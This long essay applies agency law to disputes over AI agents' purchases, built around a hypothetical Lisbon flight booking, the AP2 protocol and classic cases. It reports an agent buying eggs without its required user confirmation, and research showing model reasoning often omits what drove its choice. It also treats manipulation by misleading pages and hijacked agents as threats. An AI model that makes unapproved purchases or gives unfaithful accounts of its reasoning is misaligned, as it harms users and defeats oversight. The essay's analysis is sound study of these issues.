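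Luitel proposes that the operator keep both the user's original request and the approved limits, so that an investigator can compare them. This would help the Lisbon user, whose request does mention the conference. American law may move partly this way. The AI AGENT Act, a Senate bill from July 2026, would generally require agents of this kind to keep real-time records of their actions. Luitel points out that it would not expressly require a chain of evidence across companies, from the user's request to the final outcome.

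### Why the checks are so narrow

AP2's checks are deliberately narrow. One of its principles is that trust in a payment cannot rest only on interpreting a language model's output, and it treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker. A misleading product page might persuade an agent that 620 euros is a reasonable price, but a program that compares the price with a 400-euro limit would still reject it. Using a language model as the verifier would bring back some of the risk of being misled.

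The credential provider, the merchant, the merchant's processor and sometimes the card network all check parts of the same purchase, and they also have to agree. A dispute body may repeat the checks months later. If an airline considered a flight suitable for the user and the credential provider did not, the purchase would stall, and neither could easily show that the other was wrong. With a numerical limit and a shared data format, they should all get the same answer.

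Speed is another reason for automatic checks. In one of AP2's examples, a user asks for two concert tickets as soon as they become available, close to the main stage and for no more than $1,000. An agent that has to wait for someone to consider the user's wishes may lose the tickets. But no constraint type covers "close to the main stage". The agent would have to convert that phrase into a list of acceptable ticket IDs, and the verifier could check only whether the tickets were on that list.

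Privacy also restricts the checks, because both formats use selective disclosure, which lets an agent reveal part of a signed record and hide the rest. The record contains a hash in place of each hidden value, computed from the value and a random string. To reveal a value, the agent sends it and its random string to the verifier, which recomputes the hash and looks for it in the signed record. A user can therefore approve two shoe shops without either shop learning about the other.

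AP2 requires the agent to reveal only what each check needs. An agent can't get around a list of merchants or products by hiding entries, because a hidden entry does not count as approved. But the rule also leaves a verifier with little context for judging a purchase. AP2 is also designed to keep users' prompts private, so the airline would not normally receive even the sentence about the conference. The traveller's calendar would have helped here, but most travellers would probably prefer an airline that can't read it.

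### Adding an arrival time

More types of constraint may help. Borthwick and Msebenzi (2026) propose a new family of them in *Verifiable Intent*, an Internet-Draft (a working document for internet standards). They point out that the existing types describe the transaction but not the conditions around it. For example, an agent can hold a valid mandate to buy shares on an exchange that has halted trading. Under their proposal, the mandate would name an outside source that signs statements about such conditions. The verifier would need a recent statement from that source before it evaluated the other constraints.

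This could also deal with a cancelled conference. If the mandate required a recent statement from the organisers that the event was going ahead, a booking made the day after they cancelled would fail the check. But the organisers would have to run a signing service, which seems a lot to ask of most conferences.

Adding constraint types makes practical sense. Many failed flight bookings presumably go wrong in familiar ways, such as a late arrival, the wrong airport or a connection that is too short. An operator could add a constraint type for each as complaints came in, which would help later users. Adding types is also fairly safe, because a verifier that does not recognise a new type must reject the mandate rather than ignore the constraint.

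Suppose the Lisbon form had a fourth line, "arrive before 09:00 on 14 May", in Lisbon time. The 13:00 flight now fails, and the 07:30 flight for 380 euros passes. But the user lives in Berlin, and the agent finds a cheaper flight that leaves Munich at 06:00 and lands in Lisbon at 08:20. It passes all four checks, but the user can't get to Munich in time. The form has no departure city, and the user never mentioned one because it seemed too obvious to say.

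The operator can add a departure city to the constraints, but the agent might still choose a fare that allows only hand luggage when the user is bringing a suitcase of equipment for the talk. Each new constraint catches a failure somebody has thought of and lengthens the list the user has to read before approving it.

Adding constraints can also block good bookings. A flight that landed at 09:05 would fail, although the user could probably still reach a 10:00 talk. If the 07:30 flight sold out, the user would need the evening flight on 13 May, which arrives well before the new deadline. The check would still reject that flight because adding a deadline doesn't correct the wrong travel date.

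Whoever writes the constraint also has to know that the deadline should be 09:00. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, use the term "intent compilation" for turning a partly specified human purpose into records that bind what software does. In AP2, the agent does this when it drafts the constraints. It could have written "before 09:00" only if it had found the talk in the calendar and allowed time to get there. An agent that had done that would probably have booked a suitable flight anyway, though the constraint would still protect the user if the agent later made a mistake or was tampered with.

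## Establishing what the agent was told and what it knew

A dispute body that looks only at the signed mandates in the Lisbon case will see a three-line form and a booking that satisfies every line. It also needs the user's original request, anything the user said later, and any other information the agent could have looked up. The body should collect this evidence before hearing arguments about what the words mean, or each side will argue from the documents it has.

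When an AI agent's purchase is disputed, the evidence is usually split among several parties, according to FBT Gibbons, a law firm that advises on such purchases. The user has an account page and a rough memory of what they asked for. The operator has the prompts, the settings and a trace of what the agent did, while the merchant has the order and the payment company has the authorisation data. The firm expects the party with the better record to strongly influence how the others classify the dispute.

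### The sources, in order of weight

Actual authority depends on what the principal conveyed to the agent, so the best evidence is usually whatever is closest to the principal's own words about the particular task. In American commercial law, section 1-303 of the UCC ranks evidence about contracts in a similar way, putting the express terms first, then how the parties have performed the contract, then their earlier dealings, and trade usage last.

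The dispute body should start with the user's instruction and insist on the exact text. A summary such as "flight to Lisbon, 14–16 May" would leave out the word "conference". If the user spoke the instruction, the recording is better than the transcript, since speech recognition can turn "fifteen" into "fifty".

The signed mandate comes next. It is hard to alter and the user approved it, but the agent drafted it, so it is partly evidence of how the agent understood the request. It deserves the most weight on points the user would have noticed on the screen, such as the price limit.

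Later messages can change both what the agent was told and what it knew. If the user writes "up to 450 is fine" before the agent books, the user has raised the limit, even though a verifier would still reject a fare of 420 euros until someone signs a new mandate.

Settings are weaker evidence because users often choose them long before the task, or never choose them. A user who left the operator's default in place has expressed less of a preference than one who once ticked "direct flights only". The dispute body needs the settings as they stood when the agent acted. FBT Gibbons lists missing settings among five possible gaps in the record that it expects to decide most contested purchases.

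Past dealings show how the principal and agent have handled similar tasks. If the user had given four talks that year and had asked the agent each time to book a flight arriving the evening before, the 13:00 flight would be hard to defend. If the user had accepted several arrivals on the day of a talk, the operator could at least argue that arriving the evening before was unnecessary.

Trade custom can fill gaps the parties left. A human travel agent who knows that a client is speaking at a conference would normally ask when the talk is. AI booking agents may not have settled customs yet, and an operator might argue that its product is closer to a search engine than to a travel agency.

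The lowest-ranking facts are those the principal never mentioned but of which the agent had notice. They are not instructions, so they rank last, but they can decide a case. Under section 1.04 of the Restatement, a person has notice of a fact if they know it, have reason to know it, have received an effective notification of it, or should know it to fulfil a duty they owe to someone else. An agent could therefore have notice of the talk without opening the calendar.

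The operator's best reply is that having access to information doesn't mean the agent had notice of it. A user may connect an inbox with 60,000 emails, and nobody expects a travel agent to read them all before booking a flight. But the calendar entries for three travel dates are a small and obvious place to look. Successful runs in Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's tests often began with that kind of query, so checking is at least practical. The operator would have a much better case if the start time had appeared only in an email from the previous autumn.

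After a dispute begins, the user's explanation of what they meant is still worth hearing, but it should count for less than any of this, because by then the user knows which flight went wrong.

### The time that counts

Under the Restatement, an agent's actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believed when it acted. DeMott gives the example of a literary agent who acts before the client's letter giving permission arrives. The client has already decided to allow the act, but the agent does not know this and so lacks actual authority. The client can still ratify the act afterwards.

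An unread restriction can count if the agent should have known of it, whereas someone who relies on a permission has to show that the agent knew of it. Suppose the user sends "please get me there the night before" at 14:00, and the agent, which checks for messages every ten minutes, books the 13:00 flight at 14:03. The agent believed that the old instruction still stood, but actual authority requires a reasonable belief. This one was probably not reasonable, because the message had already arrived through the channel that the operator provided, and the operator chose how often to check it.

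For software, the moment of acting is probably the last point at which the agent could have stopped. In an AP2 purchase, that would be roughly when it presents the closed mandates. The dispute body should reconstruct the record as it stood then. A calendar normally shows its current contents, so a talk that appears there in June may have been absent when the agent booked in April. If the organisers set the 10:00 slot only after the booking, the agent could not have known about it, and most of the user's complaint fails.

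### Hindsight

Everyone who judges the Lisbon booking knows that the user missed the talk, and people who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how foreseeable it was, even when they try not to.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested the effect of hindsight on judgments of negligence. They played 76 Stanford undergraduates a half-hour recording, with slides, about a city that had built a drawbridge and could pay an operator to watch it over the winter. One group heard a planning hearing held before the winter and decided whether a flood was likely enough to justify the expense. The other two groups heard a trial held after the city had hired nobody, debris had caught under the bridge, and the flood had damaged a bakery. They decided whether the city should have hired an operator.

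All three groups applied the same rule, from the American judge Learned Hand. A precaution is required if its cost, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. This is true when *P* is greater than *B*/*L*, so the participants had to compare their estimate of the chance of a flood with a fixed percentage.

Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023) reports that 24% of the planning group would have hired the operator, while 56.9% of the two trial groups combined said the city should have. (With 76 participants, those percentages fit 6 people out of 25 and 29 out of 51.) In one trial group's recording, the judge warned participants about hindsight and told them to consider other ways events could have gone, but that group's answers did not differ significantly from the other trial group's.

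This was a small experiment with students, but professional judges seem to have the same difficulty. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises a study by Oeberst and Goeckenjan (2016), who gave a criminal case to 84 German judges and told only some of them the outcome. Those who knew it found the harm more foreseeable and were more likely to find negligence. Their foreseeability ratings differed only for the harm that had actually happened, not for harm in general.

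In the Lisbon case, hindsight may exaggerate how conspicuous the calendar entry was among everything else the agent could read. The outcome itself didn't depend on chance, because a flight due at 13:00 could not get the user to a 10:00 talk. Hindsight could have a larger effect if the agent had booked the 07:30 flight and fog had delayed it until noon. Many people would then feel that a sensible agent would have flown the user out the night before, including some who would have called the extra hotel night a waste beforehand.

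In earlier research that Kamin and Rachlinski review, neither telling people to try harder nor paying them for unbiased answers removed hindsight bias. Oeberst and Goeckenjan trace the bias to the effort of explaining what happened, so more deliberation may not help either. They think the most effective remedy is to make people work out how the same facts could have led to a different result. But the jury instruction that failed in the drawbridge experiment included a version of that advice, so an instruction from the judge may not be enough.

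A more reliable method is to hide the outcome from whoever is judging. Courts can split a trial so that the jury decides on fault before it hears about the damage, but jurors usually guess that something went wrong. Oeberst and Goeckenjan think German law rules out split trials for negligence. They suggest blind expert reports instead, in which the expert sees only what the defendant could see at the time.

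A blind report should be fairly easy to arrange for an AI agent, since most of the record is digital and timestamped. The dispute body could give a human travel agent the user's request, along with the calendar and available flights as they stood at the time of booking, and ask which flight they would choose. It could include a few requests that led to no complaint, so that the expert does not go looking for a problem. If several experts open the calendar unprompted and choose the evening flight, the user has a strong argument that does not depend on hindsight.

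An outcome can still be useful evidence. The law review article *Hindsight Evidence* criticises courts for not systematically considering what a result reveals about the quality of the decision behind it. One missed talk reveals little, but if an operator's agent had booked flights for 200 speakers and 60 had landed too late, it would be reasonable to conclude that the agent did not check when they had to arrive.

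### Who has to prove it

When the evidence is incomplete, the result may depend on who has the burden of proof. The party asserting an agency relationship generally has to prove it, so an airline that wants to hold the user to the booking must produce evidence of actual or apparent authority. A user who sues the operator must usually show that the agent exceeded its authority, even though the operator has most of the evidence. A court can order the operator to disclose that evidence, and may draw an unfavourable inference if the operator has destroyed it.

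In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act requires the bank to prove that a disputed debit was authorised, and the Truth in Lending Act requires the same of a card issuer that wants to hold the cardholder liable. This may be easy to prove if the user handed over the card details, for the reasons given earlier.

Under Article 72 of the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), when a customer denies having authorised a payment, the provider must prove that the payment was authenticated, accurately recorded and unaffected by a technical fault. Even then, the recorded use of a payment instrument is "not necessarily" enough to prove that the payer authorised the payment. Article 55 of the European Commission's 2023 proposal for a Payment Services Regulation, which would replace the directive, keeps this rule. The European Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement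 on the regulation in November 2025.

This distinction between authentication and authorisation suits AI agents well. An agent with valid credentials will authenticate every payment it makes, including ones the user forbade, so a clean authentication log doesn't distinguish permitted payments from forbidden ones. But the provider can bring other evidence under the rule, and a signed mandate with the user's approval of a 400-euro limit would be strong. The Lisbon user would probably still lose against the bank. A user who had told an agent to find a shirt but not buy it would have a better chance.

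### What an agent's logs can prove

An AI agent can leave a much fuller record than a human agent. The operator may have every search the agent ran, every page it opened and the exact text the model received before it made the booking. In the Lisbon case, the log could show whether the agent opened the calendar. If it did, the text it received included the time of the talk; if not, the remaining question is whether it should have looked.

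A log of this kind still needs careful reading, because the text a model receives mixes the user's words with web pages, emails and the operator's hidden instructions, and only some of it comes from the principal. A line on an airline's website that reads "this traveller prefers flexible fares" is not an instruction, even if it appears directly below one. During long tasks, many agents also shorten earlier parts of the conversation to save space, so the operator's database may contain the user's full sentence even though the model saw only a summary of it when it chose the flight.

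The agent's stated reasons are the least dependable part of the evidence, because experiments suggest that the reasoning a model writes down is often not a faithful account of what drove its choice. This matters if, as FBT Gibbons expects, the ability to reconstruct an agent's reasoning as well as its actions will be decisive when the parties disagree about whether it went beyond its task.

Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not apply to a current agent, but a dispute body has no reason to assume the problem has gone away.

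This matters most when the operator may have had an interest in the choice. In Riedl and Desai's example of the agent that pays $450 instead of $425, the log might contain a sensible paragraph about the seller's reviews but no mention of the operator's deal with that seller. The paragraph would not prove that the agent chose the seller because of its reviews.

Asking the agent afterwards is even less useful, since the model then writes a new explanation, possibly without access to whatever produced the original choice. A better test is the researchers' method of running the task again with one thing changed. If the agent picks the $425 seller in most runs without the deal in its instructions, that is decent evidence that the deal influenced it. The operator would need to have kept the original model version, instructions and search results. The test also needs many runs, because a model can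 give different answers to identical inputs.

### Records that merchants and operators may have to produce

Merchants have started to collect evidence of their own. On 28 September 2026 Shopify, which runs checkouts for online shops, began to let AI agents in a shopper's browser place an order once the shopper agrees. News Wire's *Shopify lets AI agents place orders, NZ stores switched on* (2026) notes that merchants did not have to turn anything on. On 25 November Shopify announced that it was giving merchants more evidence to use against chargebacks on agents' orders, as PYMNTS's *Shopify Gives Merchants Proof to Fight Agentic Order Chargebacks* (2026) reported. (A chargeback is a card payment that the bank reverses after the customer disputes it.)

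Such evidence could be very helpful to a merchant whose customer denies that there was any order. It is less likely to show whether the agent followed its instructions, because the customer normally gives those to another company's assistant before checkout begins. The merchant also submits the evidence to keep the money, so a dispute body should still ask the operator for the rest of the evidence.

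In the United States, the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced on 21 July 2026, would require operators' agents to keep some of this information. The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) lists the bill as referred to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

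The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a June discussion draft from Senator Warner's office, would require an agent to keep real-time records of the actions it takes for a user and to give them to the user on request. Records that the user has already told the agent to delete are exempt, so someone who clears their history for privacy may also lose their evidence. The draft would also forbid an agent to manage purchases in ways inconsistent with the user's "directions or reasonable expectations", and terms of service could not waive these duties.

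The duty has gaps that would matter in the Lisbon case. It covers actions, so a log might list the booking but not show that the agent never opened the calendar. The draft applies to agents that deal with large online platforms, defined as those with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in a month, so it might not cover a booking made directly with a small airline. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the bill as introduced does not settle when an agent binds its user, or who bears the loss when an authenticated agent acts without authority.

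### What to preserve

The user should save their own copies as soon as they notice the problem and ask the operator in writing to keep the rest. The table adapts FBT Gibbons's list of five gaps and adds what is needed to apply the timing rule and reduce the risk of hindsight.

| What to preserve | Who is likely to have it | For Lisbon |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction, word for word | User, operator | "Get me to the Lisbon conference, 14–16 May, flight under 400 euros", with the time sent |
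| Signed mandates and receipts | Operator, airline, payment companies | The three constraints, the key that signed them, the closed mandates and the AP2 receipts |
| The approval screen | Operator | What the user saw when they approved "travel date 14–16 May" |
| Later messages | User, operator | Anything sent before the booking, with delivery times |
| Settings when the agent acted | Operator | Preferences on arrival times and hotels, marked as chosen or default |
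| Past dealings | User, operator | Earlier trips to conferences, and any complaints about them |
| Facts the agent could look up | User, calendar provider | The 10:00 talk on 14 May, and the date the user added it |
| The agent's searches and actions | Operator | Whether it opened the calendar, and whether it saw the 396-euro flight on 13 May |
| What is needed to rerun the task | Operator | Model version, hidden instructions, search results and any deal with the airline |
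| The merchant's terms at the time | Airline, operator | The non-refundable fare and the 13:00 arrival, as the airline presented them |
| The payment record | Bank, airline | 389 euros, the card or token used, and the authorisation data |
| What happened afterwards | User | The missed talk and the resulting losses, in a separate file that a blind expert does not see |

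## Reading an ambiguous instruction

Once it has the evidence, the dispute body has to decide what the instruction meant. Under the reasonable-interpretation rule, an agent who reasonably reads an ambiguous instruction has authority to act on that reading, even if the principal meant something else. So whether the Lisbon user meant "14–16 May" as conference dates or travel dates doesn't settle the dispute.

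### The test in section 2.02

Section 2.02 of the Restatement, which Open Casebook reprints in full, can serve as a procedure:

1. Did the agent know what the principal meant? If so, that meaning governs, however a stranger would read the words. A user who has discussed Costa Rica with the agent all week and then asks for a flight to San José has not authorised a flight to California.
2. If the agent did not know, how would a reasonable person in its position have read the words? That person takes account of the context, including any facts the agent had notice of, and of the agent's duty of loyalty to the principal.
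3. Did the principal ask for the act, or was it necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives? The agent's view of those objectives must also be reasonable, given what the principal conveyed and how the agency came about.

The duty of loyalty limits how an agent may read a vague instruction. If a user asks for a hotel near the venue, a disinterested agent might fairly decide that three kilometres is near enough. But if the agent's operator earns a commission from a hotel three kilometres away, the agent can't treat that hotel as "near" when there are suitable hotels next door to the venue.

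In an exercise from the textbook, a photographer, Pat, authorises her business manager, Anne, to endorse and deposit cheques. Anne understands that she may not make other agreements on Pat's behalf. A magazine then sends a cheque with a notice on the back that endorsing it releases all claims against the magazine. Anne probably has no authority to give up those claims, because she knows Pat did not mean her to. AI agents are likely to face the same problem at checkouts with boxes to tick. An agent that may buy a train ticket can presumably accept the ordinary conditions of carriage, but not enrol the user in a monthly subscription.

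In the Lisbon case, nothing suggests that the agent knew what the user meant by the dates. They are more naturally read as conference dates, which would have allowed the agent to book the evening flight on 13 May. Someone who had only the instruction could also fairly read them as travel dates, as the operator may argue, but someone who had also been told about a talk at 10:00 on the 14th would doubt that the user had ruled out flying the day before.

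### Ireland v Livingston

The leading case is *Ireland v Livingston*, which the House of Lords decided in 1872. Livingston, a Liverpool merchant, wrote to a firm of commission agents in Mauritius to order 500 tons of sugar. He set a maximum price covering cost, freight and insurance, and added that 50 tons more or less did not matter if it helped the agents find a suitable ship. The agents could find only about 400 tons within his price limit. They shipped that amount, and Livingston refused to accept it.

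The principal read the letter as calling for a single cargo of between 450 and 550 tons, which made the shipment at least 50 tons short. The agents read it as asking for roughly 500 tons in total, not necessarily all at once. On their reading, they could buy what was available at his price and send it in more than one ship if they had to, so a first shipment of 400 tons was proper.

The agents won in the Court of Queen's Bench, lost in the Exchequer Chamber and won again in the House of Lords. The letter could fairly bear either meaning, and the agents had acted on one of them in good faith, so the Lords did not need to decide whether theirs was the better reading. Lord Chelmsford thought Livingston had himself to blame, because he could have written a clearer order. Wording such as "one ship only, and nothing under 450 tons" would have protected him.

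It also mattered that the firm was acting as an agent. A seller who promises 500 tons and delivers 400 has normally broken the contract. But *Vaitalingham v Holland Colombo Trading Society* quotes an observation by Mr Justice Blackburn, one of the judges who advised the Lords, that a consignor is often an agent who merely accepts an order. Such an agent promises to make a proper effort to fill the order, which may produce only 400 tons.

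*A Digest of the Law of Agency* (Bowstead, 1919) states that if an instruction can fairly be read in more than one way, anything the agent does in good faith under one of those readings counts as authorised. In one of its examples, a principal told an agent to sell goods at a price that would realise 15 shillings a ton, net cash. The agent sold them at 15 shillings and sixpence a ton, with two months to pay. The court accepted this because the instruction could mean a price that would come to 15 shillings after allowing for interest.

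People can disagree about whether an instruction has a second meaning. Another agent in Bowstead's collection undertook to sell stock when the funds stood "at 85 or over". The court held that he had to sell as soon as the funds reached 85, although he might have thought that "or over" let him wait for a better price.

### Third parties and short messages

In *International Paper Company v. Spicer* (1906), a High Court of Australia case, a New York paper manufacturer had appointed a Sydney firm as its sales agent. The written terms required the firm to submit all contracts to the manufacturer "for approval". The firm agreed to supply paper to a customer, but the manufacturer did not perform, arguing that the firm could only pass on offers.

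Chief Justice Griffith thought the clause might also mean that the firm could make provisional contracts, which would bind the manufacturer unless it objected. He applied *Ireland v Livingston* and held that the customer was entitled to rely on any reasonable reading of the words. He reasoned that if an agent deserves the benefit of the doubt against its principal, an outsider who dealt with the agent deserves it even more. The court allowed a new trial without finding the manufacturer liable, and the jury in that trial could also treat the manufacturer's silence as assent.

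An agent whose reading of an instruction is reasonable has actual authority, which binds the principal whatever the third party knew. The customer therefore gets the benefit of a clause it said it had never seen. Likewise, an airline can rely on an AI agent's reasonable reading of a user's request without having seen the request.

*Majeed v. Weiss et al* (Bertram, 1921) concerned an ambiguous cable. Weiss was a London merchant whose agent in India, Gordon Bonas, dealt with a coconut oil seller in Ceylon. The seller's offer of 150 tons had expired, and Weiss wanted a fresh offer so that he could look for a buyer. He cabled Bonas: "Oil holidays. You cable Alim renew." (Alim was part of the seller's business name.) Bonas took this to mean that he should accept the offer if the seller renewed it, and he did so at £57 10s. a ton. The next day, Weiss refused to confirm the purchase.

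Chief Justice Bertram conceded that the cable contained no direction to accept and was not strictly ambiguous. But cables are short and leave readers to fill in gaps, and he thought a reader could reasonably infer a direction to buy. He called this a logical step beyond the earlier cases. He had other grounds for holding Weiss to the contract, including Weiss's later acceptance of 48 tons of the oil.

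Many requests to AI agents are about as short as that cable. "Renew my parking permit" almost certainly includes paying the fee, but "See if the landlord will renew" does not include signing a new lease, although an agent that had seen its user worry about housing for a month might conclude that it does. If courts follow Bertram's step, they will need to be careful about how much an agent can read into its instructions.

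Bonas did not understand the cable, so before accepting, he forwarded it to the seller and asked what it meant. The seller correctly guessed that Weiss wanted a renewed offer. An agent puzzled enough to ask the other party what an instruction means has good reason to ask its principal first.

### When the agent has to ask

The duty to ask limits the protection that *Ireland v Livingston* gives an agent. In *European Asian Bank v Punjab and Sind Bank (No 2)* (1983), Lord Justice Robert Goff accepted that agents normally expect to act on their instructions without checking them first. But if an ambiguity is obvious from the document and there is time, he thought an agent may well have to clear it up before acting, "especially with the facilities of modern communications". Leggatt (2023) quotes this passage with approval in the UK Supreme Court's judgment in *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC*.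 An agent's reading has to be reasonable, and so does its decision to rely on that reading without checking.

The duty is consistent with the sugar case because a letter from Mauritius to Liverpool took weeks in the 1860s, and the sugar might have been sold to someone else before Livingston's reply arrived.

In *Gardenhire v. Phoenix Title and Trust Co* (Krucker, 1970), an agent could have asked what an ambiguous instruction meant and didn't. A divorced father was owed money from a land sale, which the buyers were paying in monthly instalments of $200. He told the title company handling the payments to send his share of each instalment to his former wife, as support for their three children. When the buyers paid off the balance early, the company sent her $9,749.31. A year later the father learned that the children were in foster homes.

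His letter referred to monthly payments, which suggested that a lump sum should go to him. But it also allowed for the arrangement to last until the whole balance had been paid out, and the buyers had always been entitled to pay early. The trial court found for the company, but the Arizona Court of Appeals reversed because the instructions were ambiguous and the company had a duty to call its principal. Krucker relied on the second Restatement. Under that rule, if an agent should realise that its instructions may conflict, it ordinarily has no authority to act until it has asked.

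The phrase "should realise" is important for software. Even if an operator shows that its model never detected a second meaning and acted with complete confidence, that does not help the operator if a reasonable agent would have noticed the ambiguity.

Facts outside the instruction can also create a duty to ask. In a case from the 1920s that Leggatt discusses, a customer telegraphed his bank to stop a cheque, giving the right payee and amount but the wrong cheque number, and the bank paid the cheque. The Court of Appeal held that the bank should have suspected a mistake and checked. The House of Lords found no breach on the facts, but did not question that a bank could owe such a duty.

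### Software that can ask in seconds

An AI agent can usually message its user easily, so "I had no time to ask" will rarely be a good excuse. The excuse is fair if the user is asleep and the last seat is about to be sold. Even then, the agent should consider whether it can hold the fare until morning or buy a refundable ticket.

Asking a question mainly burdens the user, who has to read and answer it. The Hand formula offers a rough guide, though it is not the legal test here. Asking is worthwhile if the burden, including any delay, is smaller than the expected loss from a wrong reading.

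Suppose the Lisbon agent had put the chance that it had misread the dates at 10%. With a 389-euro fare at stake, the expected loss is 38.90 euros even before counting the missed talk, so a ten-second question is well worth asking. If the agent is choosing between two brands of oat milk at 4 euros a carton, the same 10% chance gives an expected loss of 40 cents, and most people would rather risk getting the wrong milk than be asked.

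Whether asking helps also depends on how many questions came before. A user who gets thirty prompts a week may start approving them without reading. The question about the flight then does little good, and may even do harm, because the operator will point to the approval as authorisation. It is therefore better to ask about the actual doubt ("Are 14–16 May the conference dates or your travel dates?") than to ask a question that invites a quick yes ("Book TP533, arriving 13:00, 389 euros?"). The answer to the first question also shows the agent what this user means by dates in a request, so it need not ask again.

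Experiments suggest that agents often guess when they should ask. In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2025) removed details from descriptions of programming problems and let models question a simulated user who had the full version. The models had trouble telling complete descriptions from incomplete ones, and tended not to ask questions unless the prompt encouraged it. When they did get answers, they solved considerably more of the problems, which makes their failure to ask harder to excuse.

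Data from real use are somewhat more encouraging. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that on the most complex tasks, its coding agent, Claude Code, stopped for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. This doesn't show how often it guessed when it should have asked, and programmers at their desks are easier to reach than travellers. The report also found that new users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Some experienced users had probably come to trust it, and others may just have grown tired of approving each step.

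### Where agents must follow the exact words

Some agents, most clearly banks, have much less room for interpretation. A bank acts as its customer's agent when it makes a payment for them.

In the Philipp case, fraudsters persuaded a couple to send £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. Mrs Philipp gave the instructions in person at a branch, and the bank phoned her to confirm before making each of the two payments. She later argued that the bank should have refused to pay if it had reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. The Supreme Court disagreed, because a bank has a strict duty to carry out a clear and authorised instruction, and whether the payment is wise is not its concern. A bank that pays without authority also can't charge the customer's account, however careful it was.

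But this strictness applies only once the meaning is clear. Leggatt says that a bank faced with an unclear instruction must use reasonable care, and he cites *Ireland v Livingston* for the protection this gives the bank. He also keeps an older exception for instructions from a customer's agent. If the bank has reasonable grounds to believe the agent is defrauding the customer, it must make inquiries before paying, because the customer may not have authorised the payment. A payment order from a hijacked AI agent might fall under this exception, though the earlier cases all involved dishonest people.

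A bank's routines can affect what an instruction means. Hearsay, an Australian legal journal, describes *Tidal Energy v Bank of Scotland*, in which a transfer form named one company but gave another's account number. A witness explained that banks processed such transfers by sort code and account number alone, because checking every name would defeat the purpose of a fast payment system. The English courts found for the bank, although a customer reading the form in the ordinary way would think the name mattered.

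Letters of credit are stricter still. A buyer's bank promises to pay a seller who presents certain documents, such as an invoice and a bill of lading, and it compares those documents with the buyer's instructions without inspecting the goods. In a 1927 English case, Viscount Sumner said there was no room for documents that are "almost the same". The banks' standard rules try to prevent ambiguity. According to *Unclear or Ambiguous Instructions in the World of Documentary Credits*, the 1993 edition required instructions to be "complete and precise". Banks still received ambiguous instructions, and the usual rule for agents then applied. *Midland Bank v Seymour* (1955), one of the authorities Leggatt cites for that rule, was about a letter of credit.

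With formal powers of attorney, strictness affects the reading itself. A power of attorney is a document, traditionally a deed, that authorises someone to act for its maker. Bowstead says that it gives only the authority it confers expressly or by necessary implication. General words at the end, such as "all other business", extend only to what the specific tasks require. His examples show how much can depend on a verb:

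| Power given | What the attorney did | Within the power? |
|---|---|---|
| To "negotiate, make sale, dispose of, assign and transfer" | Pledged the property | No |
| To "sell, indorse and assign" | Endorsed the securities to a bank to secure a loan | Yes |
| To buy goods for a business and sign bills of exchange where necessary | Borrowed money and gave bills for the loan | No |
| To act in dissolving a partnership | Submitted the partnership accounts to arbitration | Yes |

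The arbitration example shows that a strict reading still permits the steps a task needs. Bowstead contrasts these documents with authority that a principal gives orally or in an informal note, which courts read liberally, considering its purpose and the customs of the trade.

There are good reasons for the difference. A stranger who deals with an attorney may have only the document, and can't ask the person who made it what "dispose of" was supposed to cover. Banks handle huge numbers of payments and charge little for each one, so they could not investigate every customer's reasons even if customers wanted them to. And the person who signs a formal document has usually had the time, and often the advice, to choose the words properly.

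The constraints in a signed mandate are much like the terms of a power of attorney, and an airline has good reason to apply them exactly. The user's sentence about Lisbon, by contrast, is an informal note. The operator's agent had both that sentence and the form, and could have asked about the sentence, so there is much less reason to be strict in the dispute between the user and the operator.

### The eggs

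The $31.43 egg purchase that Riedl and Desai mention happened in February 2025. Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the *Washington Post*, was trying out Operator, an OpenAI agent that used websites for its user. He asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. Operator went to the grocery service Instacart, where he had a credit card saved, and bought some. The eggs cost $13.19, and delivery, a tip and other charges made up the rest.

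Nothing in the reports suggests that Operator knew what Fowler meant, so the result depends on how a reasonable person in its position would have read "find". In a search for the cheapest price, the word more naturally means looking up the options and reporting back, though it can include getting something, as when someone asks a hotel porter to find them a taxi. The saved card gave Operator the means to pay, but it doesn't change this reading much, because people often have a card on file with a shop when they only want to look.

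Operator was supposed to get the user's confirmation before a purchase, and OpenAI acknowledged that this safeguard had failed. A user who knows about the confirmation step can reasonably expect that a loosely worded request won't cost any money until they approve it. This weakens the argument that the user authorized the purchase.

Buying the eggs was also not necessary or incidental to finding the cheapest ones, because Operator could have completed the search by showing Fowler a price. If it had any doubt, it could have asked him, and the eggs would not have sold out while it waited for an answer. Operator therefore probably had no actual authority to buy them, even under the reasonable-interpretation rule.

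If Fowler had written "get me the cheapest eggs you can", Operator would have been allowed to buy some, and the dispute would have been about the price. He might still have objected to the delivery charges, or to a priority fee he never asked for. A $31.43 order seems strange for someone who wants cheap eggs, but it could have been the cheapest delivery available that day. The Lisbon user did write "get me", so the agent was clearly allowed to buy a ticket.

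## When the words are met and the purpose is not

The Lisbon agent's ticket met every limit on the form, but the user complains that it was useless. Dispute bodies can't uphold every such complaint, because then no agent could safely use its judgement, but rejecting them all would let an agent do almost anything its user forgot to forbid.

### Disappointment and disregard

DeMott separates good complaints from bad ones with the example of a menagerie owner who has an agent buy animals. If the owner says "buy no more horses" and the agent buys one, the agent acted without actual authority, even if the horse was splendid and the price was low.

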